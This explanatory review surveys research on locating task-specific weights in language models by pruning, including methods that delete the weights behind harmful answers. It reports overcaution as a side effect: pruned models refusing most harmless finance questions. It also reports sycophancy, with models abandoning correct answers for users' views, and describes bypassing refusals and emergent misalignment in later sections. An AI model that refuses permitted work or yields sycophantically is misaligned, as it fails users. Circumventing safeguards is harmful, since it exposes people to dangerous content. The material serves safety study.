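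The equal accuracy is evidence against this map, but weaker evidence against specialised modules in general. Neighbouring layers may do similar work, and if so, the random set would have been almost as suitable as the community even in a specialised model. The test might also have missed a small benefit. The researchers set aside 100 questions for validation, and if they measured accuracy on these, each result has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

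Training all modules worked best, which also fits either view. It leaves many more weights free to change, so it could work best even if the modules are highly specialised. Fine-tuning also shows where a model can learn to do better on a dataset, which may not be where it stored the ability it already had.

### How weak is the localisation?

Bhandari and colleagues describe the models as lacking the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems, and they don't claim to have found a module for memory or one for language. Two findings suggest the same conclusion, namely that the skill communities match no known categories and that the map doesn't improve fine-tuning. Both hold in three models and under two pruning methods, so any strong tendency for whole modules to specialise in one of the four categories would have had a fair chance of showing up.

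An insensitive method would give the same results. If the retained shares barely reflected the datasets, the skill communities would match the categories no better than chance, and training the matched modules would work no better than training their neighbours. The results therefore don't show whether localisation in the model is weak or the method failed to detect it. Running the whole procedure on a model with a skill deliberately placed in known modules would have helped, by showing whether the map identified those modules.

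Using a different method, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found much stronger localisation in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They examined six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They scored individual neurons in the feed-forward parts rather than modules. A neuron here is one entry of the longer vector that these parts compute.

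Each problem has two versions that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score estimates how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if the neuron took its activation from the other version. The score is the difference between the neuron's two activations times the gradient of that preference. Taking the difference largely cancels out whatever the two versions have in common, such as the format and most of the words. Scores based on whole questions, like those from LLM-Pruner, don't cancel out these shared features.

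For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0%. Random sets of this size would share at most 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains overlap far more than chance would predict. When they grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand score of 0.78. Disabling a task's top neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in its domain by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

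Shared vocabulary could explain some of the grouping, since social problems mention people and feelings while physical ones mention objects and materials. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an old and much weaker model that handles such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from the rest, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The finer grouping therefore seems to depend on a model's ability to solve the problems. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training, so this isn't a perfect control.

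The scores of 0.78 and roughly 0 aren't directly comparable. Han and colleagues grouped tasks they had assigned to domains in advance, whereas Bhandari and colleagues grouped skills that a language model had assigned to questions, often several to the same question. The models also differ in size and age. But the two results need not conflict. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with language neurons also present in early ones, but that within a layer the domains used largely different neurons. If a feed-forward module has 10,000 neurons, and arithmetic depends on 100 of them and social reasoning on a different 100, then each task needs 1% of the module. Comparing these shares would show no difference between the two tasks, even though they have no neurons in common.

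## How task-specific weights are separated from weights every task needs

A weight that scores high on maths problems may be one the model needs to read or write any text, so deleting the highest-scoring weights could destroy the model's other abilities along with its maths. Researchers therefore also score the weights on a contrast dataset, which represents the abilities that should stay intact, and look for weights that score high on the task but not on the contrast dataset.

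### Single weights that a whole model depends on

Some models depend on one weight for nearly everything they do. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such a "super weight" in LLaMA-7B and compared deleting it with deleting the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger.

| LLaMA-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
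|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Without the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |

The super weight is in the feed-forward down projection of an early layer. The gate and up projections produce an unusually large input for it, and the weight amplifies this into an enormous entry in the token's vector. Later layers only add to the vector, so the entry persists through the rest of the model. Its size is the same for every prompt. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the large entry, average accuracy recovered to about 50%, so losing the entry accounts for only part of the damage.

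Deleting the super weight makes the model predict very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

Both the super weight and its input are very large, so its Wanda score should be near the top for any dataset. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B, a small open model, to check how much the large activations depend on the text. The same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes every time.

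They also confirmed the collapse in five models by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. In five other models, including Llama 3.2 1B, they zeroed the two largest weights, and almost nothing changed. They concluded that super weights are not universal. However, the super weight in LLaMA-7B isn't the model's largest weight, so a search by size could have missed super weights in those five models.

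Such parameters also occur outside the matrices. In LLaMA-2-13B, resetting one parameter of a normalisation layer raised perplexity from 5.865 to 83,224, according to *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024). After any of these deletions, the model would fail tests of every kind, including maths.

### Subtracting one ranking from another

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, remove the shared weights by subtraction. Their method, MathNeuro, has four steps:

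1. Run examples of the task through the model, compute each weight's Wanda score on each example, and add up the scores.
2. Do the same with examples from the contrast dataset.
3. In each layer, list the K% of weights with the highest scores for the task, and the K% with the highest scores for the contrast dataset.
4. Keep the weights that are on the task list but not on the contrast list.

In the earlier example with three weights, suppose that dataset A is the task, dataset B is the contrast, and each list holds two weights. The list for A contains weights 2 and 3 and the list for B contains weights 1 and 3, so only weight 2 is specific to A. A super weight would be on both lists, so the subtraction would keep it from being pruned.

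The subtraction doesn't select the weights that matter most for the task. A weight has the same size in both scores, so only differences in the inputs can put it on one list and not the other. Suppose an input has a norm of 6 on maths problems and 3 on reading questions, and a weight needs a score of at least 3 to make either list. A weight of size 0.6 scores 3.6 on maths and 1.8 on reading, so it is only on the maths list. A weight of size 2 scores 12 and 6, so it is on both lists and the subtraction removes it, even though its maths score is higher.

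| Weight reading this input | Score on maths | Score on reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | On neither list |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | Maths-specific |
| 2.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | Shared |

The weight of 2.0 has the highest maths score of the three, but it counts as shared because reading uses it too. Leaving it out is correct if the aim is to remove the model's maths ability and preserve its reading ability. The remaining set, though, includes only weights that maths needs and reading doesn't, and these may be a small part of all the weights maths needs.

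Pruning for compression should keep the shared weights. *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore adds together the general and task scores in channels the two domains share, so that pruning removes those weights last.

### Neurons that are active in few languages

An alternative is to compare many datasets at once. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) did this for languages, using language activation probability entropy (LAPE). LAPE applies to neurons in the feed-forward layers and counts a neuron as active at a token if its gate value is above zero.

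For each neuron, LAPE measures the share of tokens in each language at which the neuron is active. It divides these shares by their total, so that they add to 1, and computes the entropy of the result, −Σ p log p. The entropy is low if the activity is concentrated in one or two languages. A neuron active at 60% of tokens in each of three languages has an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three languages. One active at 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other two languages has an entropy of 0.28.

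A neuron that is active at 0.6% of French tokens and 0.02% of the others also has an entropy of 0.28, although it is rarely active. Tang and colleagues exclude such neurons by requiring a minimum level of activity, which in LLaMA-2 70B means being active at more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language. Of the neurons that remain, they select those with the lowest entropy, about 1% of all neurons.

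Zeroing one language's neurons in LLaMA-2 70B mainly harmed that language and its relatives. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4 gave the intact model's French answers an average grade of 4.19. The grade fell to 2.50 without the French neurons and to 2.57 without the Spanish ones, but only to 3.69 without the Japanese ones. Removing the Spanish neurons may harm French partly because LAPE can assign one neuron to several languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a shared neuron still counts as language-specific if its entropy is low enough.

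### Deleting maths from five models

Christ and colleagues tested MathNeuro on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B, and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The task dataset was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The contrast dataset was either RACE, which tests reading comprehension, or MMLU. They scored the weights on 500 random examples from each dataset, set the maths-specific weights to zero, and repeated the procedure five times with new examples.

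They compared MathNeuro with three other ways of choosing which weights to delete. The first took the top weights by Wanda score on GSM8K without subtracting any. The second was LAPE, using GSM8K, RACE and MMLU in place of languages. The third chose a random set of weights of the same size as MathNeuro's.

Deleting MathNeuro's set eliminated the ability to solve GSM8K problems in all five models, while accuracy on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as after random deletion. Plain Wanda also eliminated maths ability but destroyed the other abilities too. In Llama 3.2 1B, it eliminated maths ability at every list size tested, down to 0.01% of the weights. LAPE gave inconsistent results that often varied widely between repeats.

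Deleting MathNeuro's set harms performance on RACE and MMLU no more than deleting a random set. This is a strong result because every weight in MathNeuro's set scores near the top for maths, while most weights in a random set have low or middling scores. The subtraction therefore seems to have spared most of the weights RACE and MMLU need, which the plain ranking did not.

When Christ and colleagues located the weights with GSM8K, the pruned models also failed on three maths collections that were not used in the scoring: EGSM, MATH and MathQA. They mostly kept their performance on common-sense questions and on predicting Wikipedia text. The dialogue test MuTual was uninformative because the models seemed to be guessing on it whichever weights were removed. Locating the weights with MATH instead of GSM8K gave similar results.

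With only one example from each dataset, MathNeuro still separated maths from the other abilities better than the alternatives did, but it damaged the other abilities more than it did with 500. In Llama 3.2 1B, the sets of weights it found from two different random samples of at least 100 examples overlapped by about 95% or more. This shows that the choice of examples hardly affects which weights are found, but not that those weights are specific to maths, since weights that process the typical wording of GSM8K would recur just as reliably.

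### How large the set is and where it lies

In Llama 3.2 1B, the maths-specific set contained 1.84% of all parameters with RACE as the contrast dataset and 1.51% with MMLU. The maths and contrast lists each held 15% of the weights in a layer, so more than four-fifths of the maths list must also have been on the contrast list. Two random lists that long would share only about 15% of their entries. Most of the weights that score high on maths problems also score high on reading or general knowledge, which explains why the plain ranking did so much harm.

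The set was spread about evenly over the layers. This mainly shows that MathNeuro's two lists overlap to a similar degree in each layer, because each list takes the same share of weights from every layer. Christ and colleagues instead infer that models distribute maths through all their layers rather than concentrating it in a few.

*Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) proposes instead that reasoning depends mainly on one kind of module, the attention output projection. This is consistent with the even spread over layers, since every layer has one.

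### Making the weights larger

Christ and colleagues also tried to strengthen the models' maths ability by multiplying the maths-specific weights by a constant. On GSM8K, a factor of 1.1 worked best for the four smaller models and 1.01 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 4–17%, with no meaningful loss on RACE or MMLU. On MATH, with smaller factors for most models, the relative gain was 5–35%.

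In some models, scaling random weights sometimes helped too. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026), a later study that applied the same interventions in several languages, found that scaling mainly corrected calculation mistakes and rarely the logic of a solution. If so, the located weights may have more to do with carrying out arithmetic than with deciding which calculation a problem requires.

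The gains are weaker evidence than the deletions because they are small. Christ and colleagues tested on 200 GSM8K problems, where an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Testing both versions of a model on the same problems reduces this noise, but the researchers tried several factors and list sizes and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate a gain.

### Dividing the scores instead of subtracting the lists

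Before MathNeuro, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, had used a ratio to find neurons that a model needs for one dataset and not for another. They call the method selective pruning. The dataset whose ability they want to remove is the forget dataset, and the contrast is the retain dataset. A neuron's score is

importance on the forget dataset / (importance on the retain dataset + ε),

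where importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They delete the neurons with the highest ratios, 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time, and recompute the ratios after each step in case other neurons have taken over the work of the deleted ones.

Researchers pruned OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, to remove its ability to predict computer code while trying to keep its ability to predict general text. Accuracy on code could fall by about 35% with a 5% fall on general text, and by about 80% with a 20% fall. There was no sharp point at which the ability to predict code disappeared.

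The ratio and subtraction methods can treat the same neuron differently. Suppose neuron P has an importance of 0.02 for code and 0.001 for general text, while neuron Q has 10 and 4. If ε is negligible, P's ratio is 20 and Q's is 2.5, so the ratio method deletes P first even though P is barely active on either dataset. If the lists include only strongly active neurons, subtraction deletes neither, because P isn't on the code list and Q is on both lists. The ratio method can still delete Q later, but subtraction won't unless the lists change.

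A ratio also wouldn't work well with Wanda scores. Dividing a weight's score on one dataset by its score on another cancels the weight's size and leaves only the ratio of the input norms, so the method would rank inputs rather than individual weights. Pochinkov and Schoots avoid this problem because they delete whole neurons.

### What the contrast dataset leaves in

Weights are "maths-specific" only relative to the contrast dataset. Christ and colleagues removed weights that are also used for RACE or MMLU. GSM8K differs from these multiple-choice tests in subject, but it is also full of numbers and requires several sentences of working. A weight that helps a model write quantities or keep track of a long solution could therefore remain after this step even if it isn't used for maths.

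A contrast dataset can also be too similar to the task. MMLU includes some maths questions, as Christ and colleagues acknowledge, so subtracting its top weights may remove some weights the model uses for maths. This might be why the set was smaller with MMLU than with RACE, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

Pochinkov and Schoots found that code was easier to separate from general text than Python was from code in general. This makes sense, since programming languages share loops, variables and much of their punctuation. Because separability depends on which two abilities are compared, researchers who report that an ability is separable should say which ability they separated it from.

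Using several contrast datasets, each sharing a different feature with the task, could reduce this dependence. For GSM8K, one might contain step-by-step solutions to puzzles without numbers, and another might contain news reports full of prices and dates. Subtracting the top weights for both would leave fewer weights that GSM8K uses only because of its format or its numerals. But each subtraction also removes weights that maths shares with the contrast dataset, and the remaining set could become too small for deleting it to have any effect.

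### How K affects the result

K determines which weights count as shared. At a very low K, both lists contain only a few weights, so subtracting one from the other leaves few to delete. At 100%, both lists contain every weight, so the subtraction leaves none. At values in between, a small difference in rank can determine whether a weight counts as shared. With K at 15%, a weight that ranks in the top 14.9% for maths and the top 15.1% for reading is maths-specific, while one in the top 0.1% for maths and the top 14% for reading is shared.

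Christ and colleagues tried eight values of K between 0.01% and 15% and reported the one that worked best for each model. For deletion, the best K was 15% for Llama 3.2 1B, 5% for Phi 1.5 and Gemma 2 2B, 1% or 2.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, and 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. K limits the size of the set, so in Llama 3.1 8B the set could not have exceeded 1%. The figures of 1.51% and 1.84% therefore don't measure how much of a model is devoted to maths.

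Choosing K by its results is unlikely to explain the deletion findings. The effect on maths was very large, and the values chosen for GSM8K also worked when the researchers repeated the deletions with MATH. The method also works over a range of values, at least in Llama 3.2 1B. In that model, GSM8K accuracy fell as K increased to about 5%, levelled off, and began to rise again above 10%, where the two lists overlapped more.

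The best K for scaling was much less stable. In Phi 1.5, it was 0.1% or lower for GSM8K but 15% for MATH. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was 5% for GSM8K and 10% for MATH. Two maths datasets should give more similar values if both depend on one well-defined set of maths weights. The gap in Phi 1.5 suggests either that the two datasets depend on different weights or that noise determined which K came out best.

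### Losing maths or losing the written solution

A pruned model could fail GSM8K without losing any mathematical ability. The researchers used chain-of-thought prompting, giving the model eight worked examples and expecting a solution in the same style. To get a problem right, the model has to write a coherent series of steps and end with the correct number. If deleting weights damaged its ability to write coherent steps, its score would drop to zero even if it could still add and multiply.

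The sample outputs make this plausible. In one problem, Betty has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet, gets $15 from her parents and gets twice as much from her grandparents. The intact Llama 3.2 1B correctly works out that she needs another $5. After deletion with RACE as the contrast dataset, the model writes that the grandparents gave her $2, then $15, and keeps repeating the sentence about $15. It never doubles the 15, which looks like a failure at maths, but it also never completes a solution. Christ and colleagues describe the failure as an inability to generate an effective chain of thought.

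Two observations suggest that the model didn't lose only the format. The same pruned model could still write a long, mostly coherent explanation of a medical diagnosis. It also did badly on MathQA, a multiple-choice test that doesn't require a written solution. If the intact models scored well above chance on MathQA, the loss there must have another cause, though that cause could be how the models read numbers rather than how they calculate.

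Changes in formatting can also raise a GSM8K score. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, deleting a very small set of supposedly maths-specific weights from the Qwen3 4B model improved some of its answers. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model had mainly become better at formatting its answers and following the examples in the prompt. Some of the weights that the subtraction identifies therefore affect how a model presents an answer, and researchers can't tell this effect from a change in mathematical ability by looking at GSM8K accuracy alone.

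Pochinkov and Schoots also ask whether their deletions remove knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like a program, but they leave this question to future experiments. For maths, one could test the pruned model on bare sums such as 17 + 25, with a choice of answers, and on problems without numbers that require step-by-step solutions. A model that has lost only its ability to do maths should fail the sums but still solve the other problems. If it can do the sums but not the step-by-step problems, the deleted weights were needed for writing out a solution.

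## What deleting the located weights shows about a behaviour

Deletion can also show how a model's behaviours are related. If deleting the weights behind one behaviour leaves a related one intact, the two must depend at least partly on different weights. Orgad and colleagues used this reasoning to study how language models write harmful answers. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests as part of alignment training, but the models still write harmful answers when something bypasses the refusals. Researchers knew much less about what produces these answers than about what produces the refusals.

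### How B-TAP chooses the weights

The method is called Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning, or B-TAP. It has four steps:

1. Collect examples of the behaviour. For harmful answers, these were the model's own answers to 412 AdvBench requests, with its refusals bypassed.
2. Multiply each weight by its gradient on these examples. The sign shows which weights support the behaviour, and only those are candidates for deletion.
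3. Score the weights again on benign data, this time ignoring the sign. The benign data were 412 ordinary instructions and answers from a dataset called Alpaca, without any that concern safety.
4. Take the top fraction q of the first ranking, drop every weight that is also in the top fraction p of the second, and set the rest to zero.

The last step, as in MathNeuro, removes from one list the weights that also appear on the other, but the lists are much shorter. MathNeuro's held up to 15% of the weights, whereas for Llama 3.1 8B the list for harmful answers held 0.004% (q) and the benign list 0.07% (p). The final sets contained roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters. On these figures, at least three-quarters of Llama's list for harmful answers must also have been on the benign list.

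The researchers tried many combinations of p and q on another 100 AdvBench requests and chose the one that best preserved factual accuracy while keeping harmfulness below a set limit. A good result therefore shows that a separable set of weights exists, but as with MathNeuro, the size of the set doesn't measure how much of the model is involved in the behaviour.

B-TAP worked much better when the researchers scored the weights on plain text, without the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's. They suspect that with the markers, the scores pick out weights that process the layout of a conversation.

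### How much harmful answering the models lost

The main tests gave the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B 150 HEx-PHI requests about malware, physical harm, hate speech, adult content and privacy violations. An automatic classifier, StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 to 1. A high score requires specific and relevant information, so an answer that doesn't refuse but lacks that information scores low. The researchers bypassed refusals when measuring harmful answers, because refusals would hide what a model could otherwise write.

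Deletion reduced harmfulness in all three models, but the size of the reduction depended on the test. In the strictest test, where the models had almost no ability to refuse, deletion could reduce harmfulness on the held-back AdvBench requests by 82% to 95% while lowering accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, by at most 5 percentage points. On HEx-PHI, Llama's average score in the same strict test fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen 32B model still scored 0.46. The two comparisons may have used different values of p and q, but the gap still suggests that some of the deleted weights matter more for AdvBench requests than for harmful requests in general.

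Orgad and colleagues also tried five other ways of getting round refusals. The reductions ranged from 32% to more than 99%, depending on the technique and the model.

Pruned models that could still refuse harmful requests did so more often than before pruning. Those that could no longer refuse often wrote repetitive or meaningless text. The increase in refusals therefore explains some of the reduction in harmful responses, but not the part that remained when the models couldn't refuse.

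### What else the models lost

Deleting the weights slightly reduced the models' general abilities. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen 14B. The average over a set of reading and reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58% in Llama and from 66% to 62% in Qwen 14B. The largest losses were on tests of following instructions, where the pruned models tended to refuse requests they should have carried out.

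To examine this caution more closely, the researchers wrote harmless questions about personal finance. They chose the topic because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading. The intact Llama model refused 2.3% of these questions and the pruned one refused 70.1%. Qwen 14B seldom refused even after pruning, but it began 73% of its answers with an apology, which it had never done before pruning. General-purpose tests would not have revealed this damage, because they contain few questions close to the topics that models refuse.

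### Random and next-ranked weights

Orgad and colleagues tested whether deleting any 80,000 weights would make a model worse at writing harmful answers. They compared B-TAP's set with random sets that contained the same number of weights from each module. They also matched the sizes of the weights, sorting those in each module into 20 size classes and drawing equal numbers from each class. Without this matching, a random set would mostly contain small weights, whose removal changes little. They drew three such sets for each model, and deleting them left both harmfulness and general abilities at the level of the intact model.

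Deleting random sets of weights shows that the score matters, but not whether the exact cut-off does. For a second control, the researchers kept the top-ranked weights and deleted a similar number ranked just below them. This reduced harmfulness, but less than deleting the top set did. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models, and it grew as refusing became harder. In Llama, deleting the next-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more than deleting the top set did.

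The importance scores therefore rank the weights usefully, but the top set doesn't contain all the weights behind harmful answers. If it did, deleting the next-ranked weights should have had no more effect than deleting random ones.

### Factual knowledge could not be separated

As a further control, the researchers applied B-TAP to factual knowledge. They scored the weights on answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, tried a range of values for p and q, and measured both factual accuracy and the harmfulness of answers. Accuracy and harmfulness fell roughly in proportion in all three models, whereas targeting harmful answers had reduced harmfulness steeply and barely changed accuracy. They found no setting that removed factual knowledge and left the ability to write harmful answers intact.

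This failure makes the success with harmful answers more convincing. B-TAP takes the top weights for one dataset, spares the top weights for another and adjusts both cut-offs for the best result. If it had also isolated facts neatly, it might be able to separate any two abilities, whatever the model is like inside. Since it failed for facts, its success with harmful answers must depend on something about those answers or the weights behind them.

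The comparison would be stronger if the second ability were one that requires few facts, such as correcting grammar. StrongREJECT gives high scores only to answers with specific information, so a model that has forgotten many facts will score lower even if separate weights handle facts and harmful writing.

B-TAP also failed to isolate the ability to recognise harmful requests in Llama. As the researchers deleted more weights, recognition, trivia accuracy and the coherence of the model's text collapsed together. They report more success with Qwen 14B, but its average score on reading and reasoning tests still fell from 66% to 51%.

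### Do different kinds of harm use the same weights?

A model might have separate weights for writing malware and for writing hate speech. If so, deleting the malware weights would not affect its ability to write hate speech. Orgad and colleagues tested this by locating weights using requests of one kind and testing the pruned model on another. They first removed any request that belonged to both kinds, such as one for malware that steals personal data.

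Deleting the weights for one kind of harm substantially reduced nearly all the others. The sets of weights for different kinds of harm also overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with the set for TriviaQA. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the study on its website under an earlier title, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. In the later title, the mechanism is "shared across harm types", which fits the evidence better because the sets overlap without being identical.

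The same weights might score high for every kind of harm because the model being tested wrote all the harmful answers, rather than because those answers are harmful. The benign answers came with the Alpaca dataset, so weights that favour the model's own phrasing could score low on them. The TriviaQA comparison makes this explanation less likely, because the model wrote those answers too and the overlap was still close to zero. But trivia answers are only a few words long, so long harmless answers written by the same model would be a better comparison.

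### Writing harmful text and recognising it

Orgad and colleagues next asked whether a model needs the same weights to write harmful text as to understand that it is harmful. They gave the pruned models two more tasks: explaining why a request is harmful and saying whether a request is harmful. At first the models refused most of these tasks as well. Qwen 14B refused 99% of the requests for an explanation, up from 1% before pruning. The table therefore shows results with refusals bypassed.

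| | Llama 3.1 8B, intact | Llama 3.1 8B, pruned | Qwen2.5 14B, intact | Qwen2.5 14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

The pruned models almost stopped writing harmful answers, but they could still explain why a request was harmful, so they must have kept the knowledge needed for an explanation. Recognition suffered more than the first three rows suggest. The pruned Llama model could still notice harm, but it also labelled almost a third of harmless requests as harmful.

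For refusing and writing harmful answers, the researchers report a double dissociation. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers left the models able to refuse, and deleting those behind refusals left them able to write harmful answers. (They also cite a finding by Wei, Huang and colleagues from 2024 that a model's safety behaviour depends on less than 3% of its weights.)

A double dissociation is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms when the two behaviours exclude each other. A model can't both refuse a harmful request and fulfil it, so anything that makes refusals rarer will tend to make harmful answers more common. A single mechanism that chooses between refusing and answering would produce much the same pattern if one deletion shifted it towards answering and the other towards refusing. The best evidence against a single mechanism is that harmful answers remained less common even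 when the model could no longer refuse.

The weights behind harmful answers, though few, are also spread over more layers than those behind refusals. For refusals, deleting only the selected weights within a short run of consecutive layers, 11% to 16% of the model, had the full effect. For harmful answers, deleting the selected weights in half of the layers was enough in Llama, but deleting those in a quarter was not. In the Qwen models, even half was not enough.

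In Llama, deleting the weights for explanations also made harmful answers incoherent, so writing and explaining were not doubly dissociated. Answers to trivia questions stayed coherent. In Qwen 14B, explanations became worse and harmful answers more common, possibly because some of the deleted weights also supported refusals. The sets of weights for the different abilities hardly overlapped (Jaccard values were below 0.033), so a small overlap doesn't guarantee that two abilities are independent. One set of weights may rely on what another computes.

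### Separability and alignment training

Harmful answers were more separable in some models than in others. Orgad and colleagues measured separability by deleting more and more weights and recording how far harmfulness fell before TriviaQA accuracy dropped by a given amount. When they allowed accuracy to drop by 5 percentage points, harmfulness fell by 47.5% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no alignment training, and by 92.2% in the chat version.

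To see when the difference arises, the researchers used OLMo 3 7B, an open model with saved copies from each stage of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness with an allowance of 10 percentage points. The models could still refuse to some extent in the weaker test but had almost no ability to refuse in the stricter one, which the researchers ran only on the chat versions.

| Copy saved after | Weaker test | Stricter test |
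|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 47.1% | |
| Further training on selected text | 54.7% | |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | |
| Training on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

The two tests give different results for the copy trained on example answers. In the weaker test, deletion appears to work well, mainly because the model's refusal rate rises from 46% to 96%. When the model can't refuse, harmfulness falls by only 38.5%. After preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, deletion works in both tests. The researchers conclude that early alignment training adds a refusal mechanism, and that later training concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in fewer, more separable weights. They call this concentration mechanistic compression.

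A 10-point allowance is generous for this model, because the intact copies answer only 33% to 45% of the trivia questions correctly. With a 5-point allowance, the reductions in the stricter test are 83.1% after preference training and 72.8% after reinforcement learning. The main contrast with the earlier stage remains, but separability no longer rises steadily.

Some evidence from other models suggests that alignment training plays a role. Mistral 7B Instruct was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. In the stricter test, deletion reduced its harmfulness by only 12.2% with an allowance of 5 points, compared with 82.3% for the chat version of Llama.

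The base versions of Qwen are harder to explain. With a 5-point allowance in the weaker test, harmfulness fell by more than 93% in both the 14B and 32B models, almost as much as in their chat versions. Orgad and colleagues note that these base models already refuse often, and suspect that their training text included examples of refusals. But by the same measure, the OLMo copy from the second stage of training refuses more often than the base Qwen 32B model (45% against 40%), and pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 46.4%. How often a model refuses before pruning therefore doesn't predict separability well.

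Across models, larger reductions in harmfulness were associated with larger increases in refusals after pruning (correlation 0.66). Some correlation is inevitable, since a refusal counts as a harmless answer. The saved copies of OLMo also differ in both the total amount and the type of training they have had. The researchers acknowledge that separating these effects would take a controlled experiment, with two copies trained for equally long but only one of them trained on safety.

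Model size matters too. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, harmful answers were inseparable from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. They were separable at 7 billion, but with a considerable loss of general ability, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

### Weights behind emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues also used B-TAP on behaviour a model had not yet learned. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained only on bad medical advice may suggest theft to someone unhappy in their marriage. The researchers used 6,000 examples each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

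For each topic, they trained a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer the questions from the remaining 1,000. They used those answers to score the weights of the original model, deleted the top-ranked ones, and then trained the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. If the deleted weights help bad behaviour spread, the pruned model should learn the bad advice but behave normally elsewhere.

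Asked eight open-ended questions, the pruned models gave fewer coherent, misaligned answers unrelated to the training topic. They still gave bad advice on the topic itself about as readily as the unpruned models. In most cases, deleting weights located with one topic also reduced the spread of misalignment after training on another. Deleting the same number of random weights had no such effect, and deleting the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally. The spread of misalignment and the harmful answers therefore seem to depend largely on different weights.

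The side effects were less consistent than for harmful answers. For instance, deleting the weights located with the extreme sports dataset made Qwen 14B considerably worse at programming. The original model didn't behave badly, so the deleted weights can't have stored the bad behaviour, but training seems to use them when that behaviour spreads.

### What a little training brings back

The weights that B-TAP finds are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, and they are necessary only if the model isn't trained further. After training on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models recovered much of the lost behaviour. Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model about malware, weapons and fraud, so most of that knowledge must have survived the deletion. The deleted weights seem to have helped the model use that knowledge in its answers, and other weights could serve the same function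 after a little training.

The recovery was incomplete. Another language model rated from 1 to 10 how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions. Unpruned models given the same training had a median rating of 9, and pruned models were rated lower. Some of the pruned models' answers had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but no usable content. StrongREJECT often scored these almost as high as real harmful answers, so it probably overstates how much ability returned.

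### Deleting 1,000 weights to reduce sycophancy

A model is sycophantic about facts if it gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, a later study, used B-TAP to test whether this behaviour has its own weights or is part of a general, often useful ability to revise an answer when the conversation contains new information. One of the later study's three authors also led the B-TAP study, so it isn't an independent test of the method.

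The study first measured how often models adopted a suggested answer. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When it came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%. The model that yielded less to users also yielded less to reliable sources. But this correlation can't show that both behaviours depend on the same weights, so the researchers then tried deleting weights.

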